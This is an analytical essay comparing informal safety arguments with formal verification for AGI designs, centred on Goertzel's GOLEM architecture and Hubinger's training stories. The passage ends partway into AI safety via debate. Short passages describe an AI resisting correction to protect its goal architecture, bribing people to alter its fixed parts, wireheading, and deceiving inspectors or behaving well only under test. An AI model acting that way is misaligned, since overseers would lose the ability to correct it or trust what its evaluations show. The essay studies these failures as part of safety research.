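# Informal safety arguments for AGI architectures, compared with formal verification

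## What counts as an informal safety argument and what counts as formal verification

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can learn and reason across roughly the range of tasks people can handle. Researchers have long worried that such a system might do serious harm, particularly if it can rewrite its own program and so change its goals. Anyone who proposes a design should therefore explain why it would behave safely. Some designers offer an argument in words, and others hope for a mathematical proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, considered both when he discussed AGI that would be "provably Friendly", meaning provably disposed to act for human benefit. According to Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, the proof could be mathematical or could consist of "very tight lines of rational verbal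 argument".

An informal safety argument is reasoning in ordinary language from stated premises about a design to the conclusion that the system will behave safely. One example is Ben Goertzel's argument for GOLEM, a design for an AGI that improves itself while keeping its original goals. Formal verification is a proof, usually checked by machine, that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a mathematically stated property. An informal argument is about the system itself, running on real hardware among real people, and its conclusion can be false even if every premise is true. A correct formal proof guarantees that the property always holds for the model, but the model may not represent the system accurately.

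### Three senses of "informal"

People use "informal" to describe a mathematician's published proof, an argument that allows for exceptions, and a hunch. Safety arguments are usually not informal in the way mathematics is, and the reply that "most mathematics is informal too" helps only those that are.

Proofs in journals and textbooks mix ordinary language with symbols and leave many steps for the reader to fill in. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, follow the convention of calling these informal proofs. They keep "formal" for derivations inside a fixed proof system, where every dependence of the conclusion on the axioms is explicit and a machine could check it. On what philosophers call the Standard View, a correct informal proof can become a formal derivation, given enough work. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) describes Hamami's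 account of that work. A mathematician first rewrites the prose so that each step applies a higher-level rule accepted in the field, then breaks those steps down into the field's primitive rules, and finally replaces these with the rules of a purely formal system. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), who criticise the Standard View in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, accept that mathematicians can generally formalise a correct proof, and deny only that this is what makes the proof valuable.

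A formal proof of a theorem does not show that every prose proof of it is correct. DeDeo and Duede give a faulty argument that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest. Multiply together all the numbers up to N and add one, and call the result M. No number from 2 to N divides M, therefore M is prime, and M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. But it does not follow that M is prime. If N is 5, for instance, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct proof needs only some prime factor of M, which must be larger than N. Proof systems contain correct formal proofs of the theorem, but these would not expose the error because none of them includes the faulty step. Similarly, a machine-checked proof about an AGI design would not show that the explanation its designers published alongside it was correct.

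The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but further information can still overturn it. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that nobody can rationally reject the conclusion of a deductive argument without also rejecting a premise, whereas this is possible with a defeasible argument. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia would force them to give up that conclusion, even though all their earlier observations still stand.

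A defeasible argument cannot be turned into a proof of the same conclusion from the same premises, because the conclusion does not follow from them. Writing every exception into the premises is impractical because, according to the Stanford entry, the statement becomes very cumbersome and there are exceptions that nobody has yet met or may be able to imagine. Logicians have built formal systems for defeasible inference, such as Ray Reiter's default logic, and a computer can apply their rules. But the conclusions can still be withdrawn, so putting the argument into symbols does not make it deductive. Most informal safety arguments are defeasible, since they concern machines and surroundings that nobody can describe completely.

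An intuition has no stated premises, so a critic can disbelieve it but has no step to attack. Intuitions and informal arguments often appear in the same text. Goertzel (2010), in *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?*, a blog post about AGI that keeps its goals, offers the intuition that proving such a result "shouldn't be sooooo hard" if the system has some fixed outer structure. Later in the post he gives an informal argument. He describes a meta-architecture, a fixed outer design that governs how the programs inside it are searched for, tested and replaced, and conjectures that the system would preserve this design while pursuing its goal. He explicitly assumes that the component that evaluates the goal works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware, and he says that he has not proved the result.

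Some work falls between informal argument and formal proof. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) applies fixed-point theorems to the goals of systems that modify themselves. These theorems give conditions under which a process has a state that it leaves unchanged. The paper describes its analysis as "semi-formal", with the mathematics roughly sketched and far from full rigour. Such a sketch may become a proof, but until someone completes the proof, it is sensible to treat each gap as an additional premise.

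### What makes an informal argument careful

In a careful informal argument, the author states the premises so that a reader can check them, and specifies the system, setting and purpose the argument covers. The author also names the conditions under which the argument would fail, and keeps the steps separate enough for a critic to reject one and see what else depends on it.

Goertzel's 2010 conjecture does well on some of these counts. Its scope is narrow and explicit. He calls a system steadfast if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and he separates that question from whether the goals are any good. He also admits that one of his two assumptions is shaky, because it is hard to estimate how well the goal evaluator would work in the real world, so a critic knows what to challenge. The main gap is that the post lists the components and states the conclusion but leaves the reader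 to work out how one leads to the other.

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin disputed the assumption that any significant argument can take strict deductive form, and provided a useful vocabulary for describing informal arguments. His standard example, which *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) covers in detail, has as its claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. The grounds (Toulmin wrote "data") are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that licenses the step from grounds to claim: a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If somebody doubts the rule, the arguer cites its backing, here the nationality statutes. A qualifier, "presumably", marks how strong the step is. The rebuttal lists the circumstances that would defeat it, such as both parents being aliens, or Harry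 having become an American citizen.

CNRS's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* presents each part of the scheme as the answer to a question a challenger might ask. Grounds answer "What have you got to go on?" and a warrant answers "How do you get there?" This distinction is useful because it separates disputes about facts from disputes about rules, and informal safety arguments tend to include many facts about the design but leave the rule unstated. The entry adds that a qualifier should reflect substantial rebuttals, not merely soften the claim. An author who calls a design "probably" safe without naming any circumstance in which it would be unsafe has given no basis for the qualifier.

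Toulmin also noticed that two relevant facts can play different roles in an argument. Harry's birthplace creates a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only rules out one exception to that presumption. Much safety evidence is of the second kind. A test that rules out one kind of failure removes an exception, but someone still has to explain why the system should be presumed safe in the first place. Engineers call a document that sets out the whole argument a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation.

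### The parts of formal verification

Formal verification needs a model, a specification, a proof and a checker.

The model is a mathematical description of the system. For a program, it usually consists of the possible states, a starting state, and a rule for how each instruction changes the state. If the property concerns effects outside the computer, the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone could write a good one for an AGI, because the physical world is complex and there is no complete and consistent theory of physics. Yudkowsky, whom Goertzel quotes in the 2010 post, answers that the proofs would concern only what happens inside "the highly deterministic environment of a CPU". They would show, for example, that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and will preserve this property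 as it modifies itself. They would not guarantee a good physical outcome.

The specification is the mathematical statement of the property to be proved. It may not fully capture what people meant by "safe", and this difference is called the specification gap.

*Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) defines a proof as a finite list of formal sentences, each of which is an axiom or assumption or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. A proof checker is a program that confirms, step by step, that the list obeys these rules. It need not find the proof, and its check does not depend on how the proof was found. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL are widely used systems of this kind, known as proof assistants.

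In Lean, the user first writes a statement and then a construction meant to prove it, and the software checks that the construction does so. The construction often relies on automated search, and DeDeo and Duede report that the output of this search is frequently unintelligible. Human readers therefore concentrate on the statement and leave the steps to the software. This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes getting the statement right very important.

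Formal verification always depends on a defeasible argument that the symbols mean what their authors think they mean. In a well-known failure, an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, used an Isabelle definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. The formal proof followed the informal one faithfully and broke no rule, but it established only that everything is true of the members of an empty set. DeDeo and Duede describe the usual protection against this, which is to try definitions out on many test cases, much as programmers test code. This gives only inductive confidence. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) quotes a passage explaining why another machine can't solve the problem. A person has to read the informal version and transcribe it, and trying to check that reading mechanically would start an infinite regress.

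### One property argued both ways

Suppose a program stores its goal in memory cell 100 and does its work in cells 0 to 99. The desired property is that the program never overwrites cell 100. For simplicity, the program's instructions are in read-only memory, so it cannot change them, but this assumption would not hold for a self-improving system.

In the informal version, a reader checks every instruction in the listing that writes to memory, finds that none writes to cell 100, and concludes that the program will not change the goal. In Toulmin's terms, the findings are the grounds, and the warrant is that a cell keeps its contents unless an instruction writes to it.

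The inspection requires more than searching the listing for the number 100. An instruction such as "write to cell 7" includes the cell number, but "write to the cell whose number is in *r*" could write to cell 100 without containing that number. Suppose the program has one such indirect instruction, *r* starts at 0, and the only instruction that changes *r* adds one and keeps the remainder after division by 100. Then *r* cycles from 0 to 99 and never reaches 100. A careful version of the argument includes this reasoning.

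The formal version begins with a model whose state after *n* steps consists of the contents of every cell, the value of *r*, and the position of the next instruction. Let *g*ₙ be the contents of cell 100 after *n* steps, *r*ₙ the value of *r* after *n* steps, and *v* the goal as first stored. The specification is that *g*ₙ = *v* for every *n*. The natural method is to show that this equation is an invariant, meaning that it holds at step 0 and every instruction preserves it. By induction, it then holds at every step.

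Step 0 is immediate, since the model starts with *v* in cell 100. Next, we assume that *g*ₙ = *v* and check each instruction. Arithmetic and jumps don't change the memory, and "write to cell 7" changes only cell 7. The proof fails at the indirect write, because *g*ₙ = *v* does not rule out a state in which *r* is 100, where the write would overwrite the goal. The program never reaches such a state, but that does not follow from the assumption.

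The standard remedy is to prove a stronger invariant, here that *g*ₙ = *v* and 0 ≤ *r*ₙ ≤ 99. At step 0, *r* is 0. The instruction that changes *r* sets it to a remainder between 0 and 99 and does not write to memory. Since *r* is between 0 and 99, the indirect write changes only a cell in that range and leaves cell 100 unchanged. The remaining instructions affect neither *r* nor cell 100. Every instruction therefore preserves the stronger invariant, which implies the specification, so checking a finite number of cases proves the specification for a run of any length.

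The two versions share their main idea, but the formal one also protects against missed cases. The checker will reject a proof that omits the indirect write, which a hurried reader may skip.

New evidence also affects an informal argument and a formal proof differently. If a log shows that the contents of cell 100 have changed, the informal argument faces what Pollock would call a rebutting defeater, a reason to think its conclusion false. If the reader's listing turns out to have omitted a library routine, the argument faces an undercutting defeater. The omission doesn't suggest that anything has happened to cell 100, but the inspection no longer supports the conclusion as it did. Neither discovery affects the theorem, which is about the model, but both call into question the further claim that the model describes this machine.

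The reason lies in the warrant, which is that a memory cell keeps its contents unless something writes to it. This assumption raises a version of what John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called the frame problem in 1969, the problem of deciding which conditions stay the same after an event. According to the Stanford entry, they needed a defeasible principle of inertia, a presumption that a condition persists unless events and known laws require otherwise. The informal argument relies on this presumption, whereas the formal model builds it into the definition of "write to cell 7", which changes cell 7 and no other cell. The CNRS entry notes that the rebuttal disappears from Toulmin's layout when an argument becomes a mathematical calculation. In the memory-cell case, the exceptions still matter, but they now bear on whether the model fits the real memory rather than on the argument itself.

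Neither version shows that the hardware works correctly. A fault in a memory chip can change cell 100 even when no write instruction is running. Goertzel's 2010 assumption that nobody interferes with the hardware covers tampering but, read strictly, not ordinary breakdown.

Neither version shows that the list of instructions is complete. An operating system or another program may have access to the same memory. One can enlarge the model to include these, but then someone has to vouch for the larger list. The problem is worse for a system that rewrites its own code, because the argument has to cover every instruction the system might ever install, including ones nobody has written yet.

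An unchanged goal does not guarantee good behaviour. The program could leave cell 100 intact but stop consulting it. Goertzel and Pitt likewise argue that an AGI with an explicit goal system is not guaranteed to pursue the goals in it, since other processes may push its behaviour the opposite way. The goal may also have been bad from the start, or may no longer suit a world that has changed. In 2010, Goertzel suspected that this last problem was the really hard one, and he wanted a goal evaluator that would update the goal's content while keeping its "spirit". A program that meets the specification above could not make such an update to cell 100.

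## GOLEM: an informal argument that a self-improving system keeps its goals

A reader can inspect the memory-cell program, but not the future programs of a system that rewrites itself. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008) describes one danger of such a system, "goal drift", in which the system starts with one top-level goal, revises its code, and ends up with a different goal as an unintended side effect. Goertzel said at the time that he had not solved the problem.

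GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, is Goertzel's proposed solution. The designer fixes the procedure by which the system chooses its future programs, rather than examining the programs themselves, and then argues that this procedure will keep choosing programs that serve the original goal. An informal argument is most useful here because it refers to what each component does rather than to its code, so it can cover programs that nobody has written. The argument also applies to many kinds of underlying AI, since Goertzel intends GOLEM to be a wrapper around other systems, such as his own open-source OpenCog.

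*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) offers "an informal but careful argument" that the design "may be capable of" preserving its goals while radically improving its intelligence. Goertzel hoped for systems that would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". Preserving goals helps with either aim only if the goals are good. The reconstruction below is based on his 2010 and 2021 descriptions of the design.

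### The components

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) lists the same components as the 2010 blog post and adds a Memory Manager. It also distinguishes a fixed GOLEM, in which certain components can never change, from an adaptive GOLEM, in which everything can change.

| Component | What it does | Can a fixed GOLEM replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores each possible future world by how well it fulfils the goal | No |
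| Historical Repository | Stores the system's past states and actions, and information about its surroundings | Its contents change, but not its structure |
| Operating Program | Controls what the system does at present | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a given program is to lead to a given future world | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on a stated measure | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have forecast the past | No |
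| Memory Manager | Decides which records to store and which to delete | Yes |
| Metaprogram | Runs the searches, divides computing resources among them and installs the best programs found | No |

A "world" here includes the system's environment and the internal state of its programs, so the Goal Evaluator can give a low score to a future in which the system has damaged itself. In *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?*, the Goal Evaluator is outside the system. The title comes from a friend of Goertzel's, who remarked that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it and keep reminding it of its original goals.

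### One cycle of self-revision

Suppose a GOLEM system has built up a record of its actions and their results. The Metaprogram uses a fixed rule to divide computing resources among searches for a better Predictor, a better Searcher and a better Operating Program.

To improve the Predictor, the Searcher proposes candidates and the Tester backtests them by comparing the forecasts they would have made in the past with what actually happened. The Metaprogram keeps the candidate that does best. It evaluates a new Searcher by the quality of the programs the Searcher finds, and uses the Predictor to estimate that quality.

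The choice of a new Operating Program matters most for safety. For each candidate *P*, the Predictor estimates the probability *p*(*W* | *P*) of each future world *W*, and the Goal Evaluator gives that world a score *u*(*W*). The Metaprogram installs the candidate with the highest expected score, which is the sum over all the worlds considered:

E(*P*) = Σ *p*(*W* | *P*) × *u*(*W*)

The new program then takes control, the results of its actions enter the Historical Repository, and the cycle starts again.

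A made-up example shows how this could protect the architecture. Suppose the Goal Evaluator scores worlds from 0 to 100 and gives 0 to any world in which the meta-architecture no longer exists. Program A would certainly keep the architecture and score 70. Program B would score 90 if it kept the architecture, but the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that it would overwrite the Metaprogram. B's expected score is 0.7 × 90 = 63, so the Metaprogram installs A.

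If the Predictor had put the risk at 10%, B's expected score would have been 81, and the Metaprogram would have installed B. Making preservation part of the goal lowers a risky program's score but does not rule the program out. For the Metaprogram to reject B at a 10% risk, the Goal Evaluator would have to score the loss of the architecture below −110.

### The argument in numbered steps

Items 1 and 2 below are the two assumptions Goertzel makes explicitly in the 2010 post. Items 3 and 4 describe the design. Items 5 and 6 are further premises the argument needs, and the rest are inferences.

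1. The Goal Evaluator does its job correctly: it scores possible worlds according to the original goal.
2. Nobody tampers with the underlying hardware.
3. The goal includes the preservation of the meta-architecture, so worlds without it score much lower.
4. The Metaprogram installs the candidate with the highest expected score, and the revision cycle cannot change the Metaprogram, the Tester or the Goal Evaluator.
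5. The Predictor is accurate enough to identify programs that would destroy the meta-architecture.
6. At least one good candidate, perhaps the current Operating Program, would preserve the meta-architecture.
7. A program likely to destroy the meta-architecture therefore gets a low expected score (from 1, 3 and 5).
8. The Metaprogram therefore installs a program that is likely to preserve it (from 4, 6 and 7).
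9. The meta-architecture is therefore likely to be intact at the next revision, when the same reasoning applies again (from 2 and 8).
10. As long as it is intact, the same Goal Evaluator guides every choice of program. The system therefore continues to pursue its original goal while it becomes more intelligent.

### What supports the steps and what would break them

**The Goal Evaluator (1).** Keeping the Goal Evaluator outside the revision cycle prevents ordinary goal drift. It also helps against wireheading, in which a system tampers with its measure of success instead of achieving its goal. When a commenter raised this problem in 2010, Goertzel replied that the system could wirehead only by modifying its meta-architecture or its Goal Evaluator, so a proof that the architecture stays the same would also rule out wireheading. This argument has some merit, because the present Goal Evaluator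 can give a low score to a future in which someone has corrupted it.

If the Goal Evaluator is wrong from the start, however, every later step still works, and the system preserves the mistake. The system would also have a reason to resist correction, because its goal includes protecting its architecture, and replacing the Goal Evaluator would change that architecture.

A self-improving Goal Evaluator would not remove the difficulty. Goertzel points out that it would need its own evaluator, a "Chinese Grandparent", and that the series would have to end with something that works differently. He suggests a human, hard-wired code, or Coherent Aggregated Volition, his proposal for combining a population's wishes by computer. If the goal depended on what people want, he expected it to move away from today's human goals, because contact with a superhuman AGI would change people's desires. The system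 would then preserve a procedure for setting goals, but not people's original goals.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, a separate informal argument that values could last for a very long time, also discusses whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain. Emulation could preserve human minds for later generations to consult about new choices. This might help keep the "spirit" of a goal as circumstances change, but nobody can yet emulate a human brain.

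Physical security and backup copies support the hardware assumption (2), as does the system's interest in preserving its architecture. An attacker, an owner who wants a different goal, or a government could violate this assumption.

The designer can write the preservation subgoal (3) into the goal. Even if the main components are already hard-wired, the Operating Program could still alter the machine through its actions in the world, bypassing the revision cycle. The subgoal counts against programs that would do so.

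It fails if the penalty is too small, as in the example of program B, or if the Goal Evaluator cannot recognise the architecture after a major redesign. For instance, a Metaprogram might still run on new hardware while some other process makes the real decisions.

**The selection rule (4 and 6).** The selection rule is a short, fixed piece of code, which makes it the easiest part of GOLEM to verify formally. Keeping the current program as a candidate gives the Metaprogram a safe option if that program is safe, so the initial Operating Program needs its own safety argument. The current program may also stop being a good option if the environment changes.

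**The Predictor (5).** This is the weakest premise. The Tester can reward a Predictor only for forecasting events in the Historical Repository, and a system that still has its original architecture has no record of ever losing it. Two Predictors could make the same predictions about every recorded event, and so get the same test results, but make different predictions about whether a new program would overwrite the Metaprogram. Only one of them would keep the system safe. The past data also come from when the system was less capable, and a new Operating Program may take it into situations unlike any it has met. Experiments on isolated copies could provide some of the missing data, but a copy in a test environment does not face everything the real system would.

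Searching through many programs makes prediction errors worse. If the Predictor overrates some candidates and underrates others, the candidate with the highest estimate is more likely than the average candidate to be overrated. The Memory Manager is another weakness because it controls which records the Tester can use and, unlike the Tester, it can change in the fixed GOLEM.

Coding agents that edit themselves provide some evidence about such loops. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) dropped the requirement for a proof before each self-modification as impractical and relied on empirical tests. According to the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), these systems tend to improve for a while and then level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its designers measure improvement. Designers may also be wrong about what a good score predicts. Wang,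 Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, note that earlier systems favoured agents with high benchmark scores, assuming that these agents would also lead to better modifications later. This supports Goertzel's view that much depends on the evaluator. But the scores measure coding ability, so a rising score is not evidence that a system would preserve its goals.

**Repetition (9).** Each instruction in the memory-cell proof preserved the invariant with certainty, but GOLEM's revisions preserve the architecture only with high probability. If each revision had an independent 0.1% chance of destroying the architecture, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 revisions. The argument therefore requires the risk per revision to fall quickly as the system improves. Better Predictors might make it fall that quickly, but more radical revisions would raise it.

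**The conclusion (10).** The conclusion is easier to reach under one of Goertzel's definitions of steadfastness than under another. He has counted a system as steadfast if it either keeps its goals or stops acting altogether, so a GOLEM that shuts down when in doubt would qualify. His 2021 definition requires a system to keep its goals while radically improving its intelligence. Steps 1 to 9 do little to show that GOLEM would improve, and Goertzel acknowledges that it may be hard to demonstrate formally that any particular version would do so at a useful rate.

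### How the argument's status changed

In March 2010 the argument was a conjecture with an unfinished proof. Goertzel wrote that he had got partway through the proof the day before, that it "seemed to be going OK", and that more practical work had distracted him. He thought the theorem could probably be proved.

The 2014 article called its argument informal, but in 2021 Goertzel described the article as containing "a sketch of a formal argument". He was referring to the same argument and did not announce a completed theorem, although the new description sounds closer to a proof. Even if a mathematician could fill in the gaps between the steps, the theorem would still need a premise about the Predictor's accuracy.

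In the 2021 review, Goertzel says he thinks the fixed version of GOLEM would lend itself better to rigorous proofs of ongoing safety. The adaptive version could learn more, and he finds it more ethically attractive because its creators would not be permanently constraining a mind far more advanced than their own. But without fixed components, the argument loses item 4 and the guarantee in step 10 that the same Goal Evaluator guides every choice. It would then rest on the system's preference for preserving its own architecture, which is itself open to revision.

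Goertzel (2020) tried a different approach, treating a system's successive goals as a series that converges to a limit. He concluded that, if the details worked out, a system could approximately preserve goals that were already fairly far along a path of repeated self-improvement. This offers little assurance about the early revisions, when the system still has the goals its human designers gave it.

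### The 2024 rejection of fixed components

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) discusses several common proposals for keeping an AGI's goals stable: making part of the system immutable, building guardrails into its motivations, appointing another AI as its guardian, or having several AIs watch one another. Goertzel has a "strong feeling" that none of these will work for systems at or above the human level.

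His reasons challenge three premises of the fixed GOLEM. He expects the adaptable parts of a system to find ways around the immutable parts. If so, the Metaprogram and Goal Evaluator could remain unchanged but not control what the system does. He also expects an AGI to ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AIs to change its fixed parts. The 2010 assumption that nobody tampers with the hardware would then depend on the system behaving well, which the argument was supposed to establish. Finally, he argues that human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so a precise copy of them is unlikely to be coherent. This makes it harder to believe that any fixed Goal Evaluator could work correctly.

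These objections do not refute the fixed GOLEM. Goertzel states them briefly, calls each one "a rats-nest of complexity", and gives no worked example of a system defeating its fixed parts. A defender could reply that GOLEM also selects programs that are expected to preserve those parts, so the Operating Program should have no reason to look for a way around them. This is a good reply if the Predictor is reliable and the Goal Evaluator is right. If either is wrong, the remaining safeguard is keeping the components fixed, which Goertzel now considers unworkable. The fixed version, which he thought best suited to proof, therefore depends on a premise he no longer accepts for the systems it was meant to control.

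### Metagoals and contraction

Goertzel's alternative keeps the idea that a system should want its goals to be stable, but removes the fixed components. He gives the system a metagoal, which is a goal about its own goals. In the simplest version, each change in the goals must be smaller than the one before. Let *G*(*t*) be the system's goals at time *t*, *N* the interval between comparisons, and *d* a measure of how much two sets of goals differ. The metagoal requires that, for some number *c* below 1,

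*d*(*G*(*t*+*N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t*−*N*))

If the first change has size δ, the later ones are smaller than *c*δ, *c*²δ and so on. All the changes together move the goals by less than δ/(1−*c*), which is 10δ if *c* is 0.9. This limits the drift, but the limit depends on the size of the first change, and the rule doesn't require comparing the current goals with the original ones.

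Goertzel expects random influences to stop the changes from shrinking to nothing, so that they settle at a small, steady level. The limit then no longer applies, because small changes can add up. For example, a thousand changes of size 0.01 in the same direction move the goals by 10.

Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the system would settle into a stable pattern. A contraction is a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The theorem is that, in a suitable space, applying such a rule repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same final point, which the rule leaves unchanged. Goertzel's "points" are probability distributions over the states of the system, including its goals, and his rule takes the distribution for one long period to the distribution for the next. He argues that the metagoal makes this rule a contraction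 on average.

The argument has a gap because the metagoal compares successive changes within one system, whereas the theorem requires two systems with different starting points to become more alike. Suppose we represent goals by numbers. One system starts at 0 and another at 100, and each adds 8, then 4, then 2, and so on. Both satisfy the metagoal with *c* = 0.6. The first approaches 16 and the second approaches 116. Both become stable, but they always remain 100 apart, so the rule that governs them is not a contraction.

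If the rule were a contraction, the problem would be worse, because systems with kind goals and systems with cruel goals would end up with the same distribution of goals. The theorem leads to one result from every starting point. The goals would be statistically stable, but the designers' original choice would have no lasting effect. A more promising theorem would cover only a limited region of similar goals and show that the system never leaves it. Different starting goals could then lead to different stable results. Goertzel lists the existence of several stable goal configurations among the ways his argument might fail, but without several such configurations, the original goals cannot matter in the long run.

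He names six other ways it might fail. The system may devote too little effort to the metagoal. Noise in the environment may be too strong, or rare disasters may cause large changes. The measure *d* may overlook important differences, and small changes in the system may have sudden, large effects. Self-modification may gradually work around the metagoal, which would be goal drift at a higher level.

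In the simplest version, the system cannot change the metagoal or the measure *d*. Later versions let both change, provided their changes also shrink. Goertzel also proposes "moderated goal evolution", which lets goals keep changing at a limited pace. For one version of this he uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists when a continuous rule maps a suitable space into itself. The system may change its goals by up to *k* in each interval, so they could move by up to *nk* over *n* intervals. The limit would give people time to notice a change, but it would not preserve the original goals. Goertzel suggests that a system might combine these metagoals, and set them aside for "more adventurous self-modification" if it could not otherwise survive or grow.

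### Why Goertzel does not expect a full proof

Goertzel planned in 2010 to prove a theorem about systems with a fixed structure and then relax the restrictions, and he has never rejected proof altogether. He did reject the Gödel machine as "obviously infeasible". That theoretical design rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. GOLEM could instead use practical, heuristic search methods, but he was unsure how strong the assumptions about those methods must be to yield interesting theorems "without hideously complex proofs".

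He also doubts that anyone could prove an AGI safe for humans. In the 2021 review he repeats the point he made with Pitt about the incompleteness of physics. By 2024 he considered absolute mathematical guarantees of an AGI's behaviour unrealistic and was no longer looking for them. He hoped instead to bias its development in a desirable direction by choosing its initial state and metagoals well.

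These reasons count against different kinds of proof. The lack of a complete physical theory makes it hard to prove that a system will have good effects in the world, but it matters much less for Yudkowsky's narrower proposal, which concerns only the computation inside the machine. The difficulty of reasoning about heuristic search directly affects that proposal, because the proof would have to cover any program the search might find. Even if both technical problems were solved, human goals would still be ambiguous, and someone would have to decide which goal the system should preserve.

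## Informal arguments for systems whose behaviour is learned

Goertzel's argument for GOLEM relies on its fixed Goal Evaluator. A large neural network has no such component. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the examples or rewards, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's score. If the trained network pursues a goal, its developers cannot identify the part that encodes it.

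An informal safety argument for a learned system must address what training produces. It needs one premise that a system aiming for a high score would behave safely, and another that training produces such a system rather than a different one that scores just as well.

### Hubinger's four questions

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven plans for training an advanced system safely. Five are versions of amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and developers then train the model to match those answers or to win the person's approval. Two use reward modelling, in which a second network learns from human feedback which behaviour to reward. Another plan trains agents in environments that favour cooperation and honesty. In microscope AI, developers would train a network to predict data and people would then study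 what it had learned. In STEM AI, developers would train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics. The last plan is debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge.

Hubinger asks the same four questions about each plan. His answers for debate, which he combines with tools for inspecting a network's internals, are typical.

| Question | What it asks | Hubinger's answer for debate |
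|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would we like a model that really tried to achieve the training objective? | Only if honest and helpful advice is the likeliest way to win, which is an open question |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that tries to achieve it? | It depends on how well the debaters can expose deception in each other |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing that lead? | Similar self-play has worked for Go, but human judges limit the amount of data |
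| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do the work people want from AGI? | In theory yes, if the debaters are arbitrarily strong |

The two questions about competitiveness belong in a safety argument because a safe method does little good if it is impractical to use. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is also quite safe, but does not reduce the existing risk.

Most of his answers identify what a plan depends on but don't settle whether it would work. Every plan includes some way of checking the model, and he doubts that a check after training would catch a model that was trying to trick the inspectors. Building the check into training might prevent deception from developing, but it could also produce a model that passes the check without having the property the check was meant to detect.

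The four questions do not work well for some plans. Hubinger thinks Microscope AI probably fails on outer alignment, because a perfect predictor might involve deceptive processes. The plan could still be safe if the inspection tools stopped such processes from arising, so a "no" to one question does not mean that a plan is unsafe.

### Training stories

In 2021 Hubinger proposed a more flexible framework called training stories. A training story has two parts. The training goal describes how the desired model would work internally and why any model of that kind would be safe. The training rationale explains why the training should produce such a model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarizes the two parts as "the model we want" and "getting the model we want", and evaluates each for competitiveness as well as safety.

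Suppose a railway wants a network that reports whether the track is clear in a photograph of a level crossing. The developers train it on 100,000 labelled photographs until it makes no mistakes on them. Their training goal is a network that recognises vehicles, people and animals by shape and reports "blocked" if any of them is on the track. They have to show that every network fitting this description would be safe enough, but such a network could report that the track is clear when a fallen tree is blocking it.

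The rationale consists of constraints and nudges. The constraints are conditions that any network produced by this training must meet, here that it fits the chosen architecture and labels all the photographs correctly. The nudges are reasons to expect the intended network rather than another that meets the same constraints. Suppose the barriers were up in every photograph of a blocked crossing and down in every photograph of a clear one. A network that used only the barriers would then label every photograph correctly. Checking a barrier is simpler than recognising a cow, so if training tends to find simple rules, this nudge would favour the wrong network.

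The developers could test for this with photographs of cars trapped between lowered barriers. If the network classifies the track as clear, the rationale has failed and the developers need better training photographs. If it misses a fallen tree, the training may have worked as planned, but the developers need a better goal. Separating the rationale from the goal lets them tell which one to fix.

GOLEM's backtests could likewise fail to distinguish a safe Predictor from an unsafe one. The problem is worse for a model that can tell when developers are testing it, because it might behave well only during the tests. Training stories do not cover systems built without training, so GOLEM's hand-written parts would still need an argument of the older kind.

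### The 2018 argument for debate

Researchers have spent eight years criticising and repairing the safety argument for debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

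The argument rests on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth. The judge doesn't have to consider every relevant point, because each agent has a reason to steer the debate towards its opponent's weakest point.

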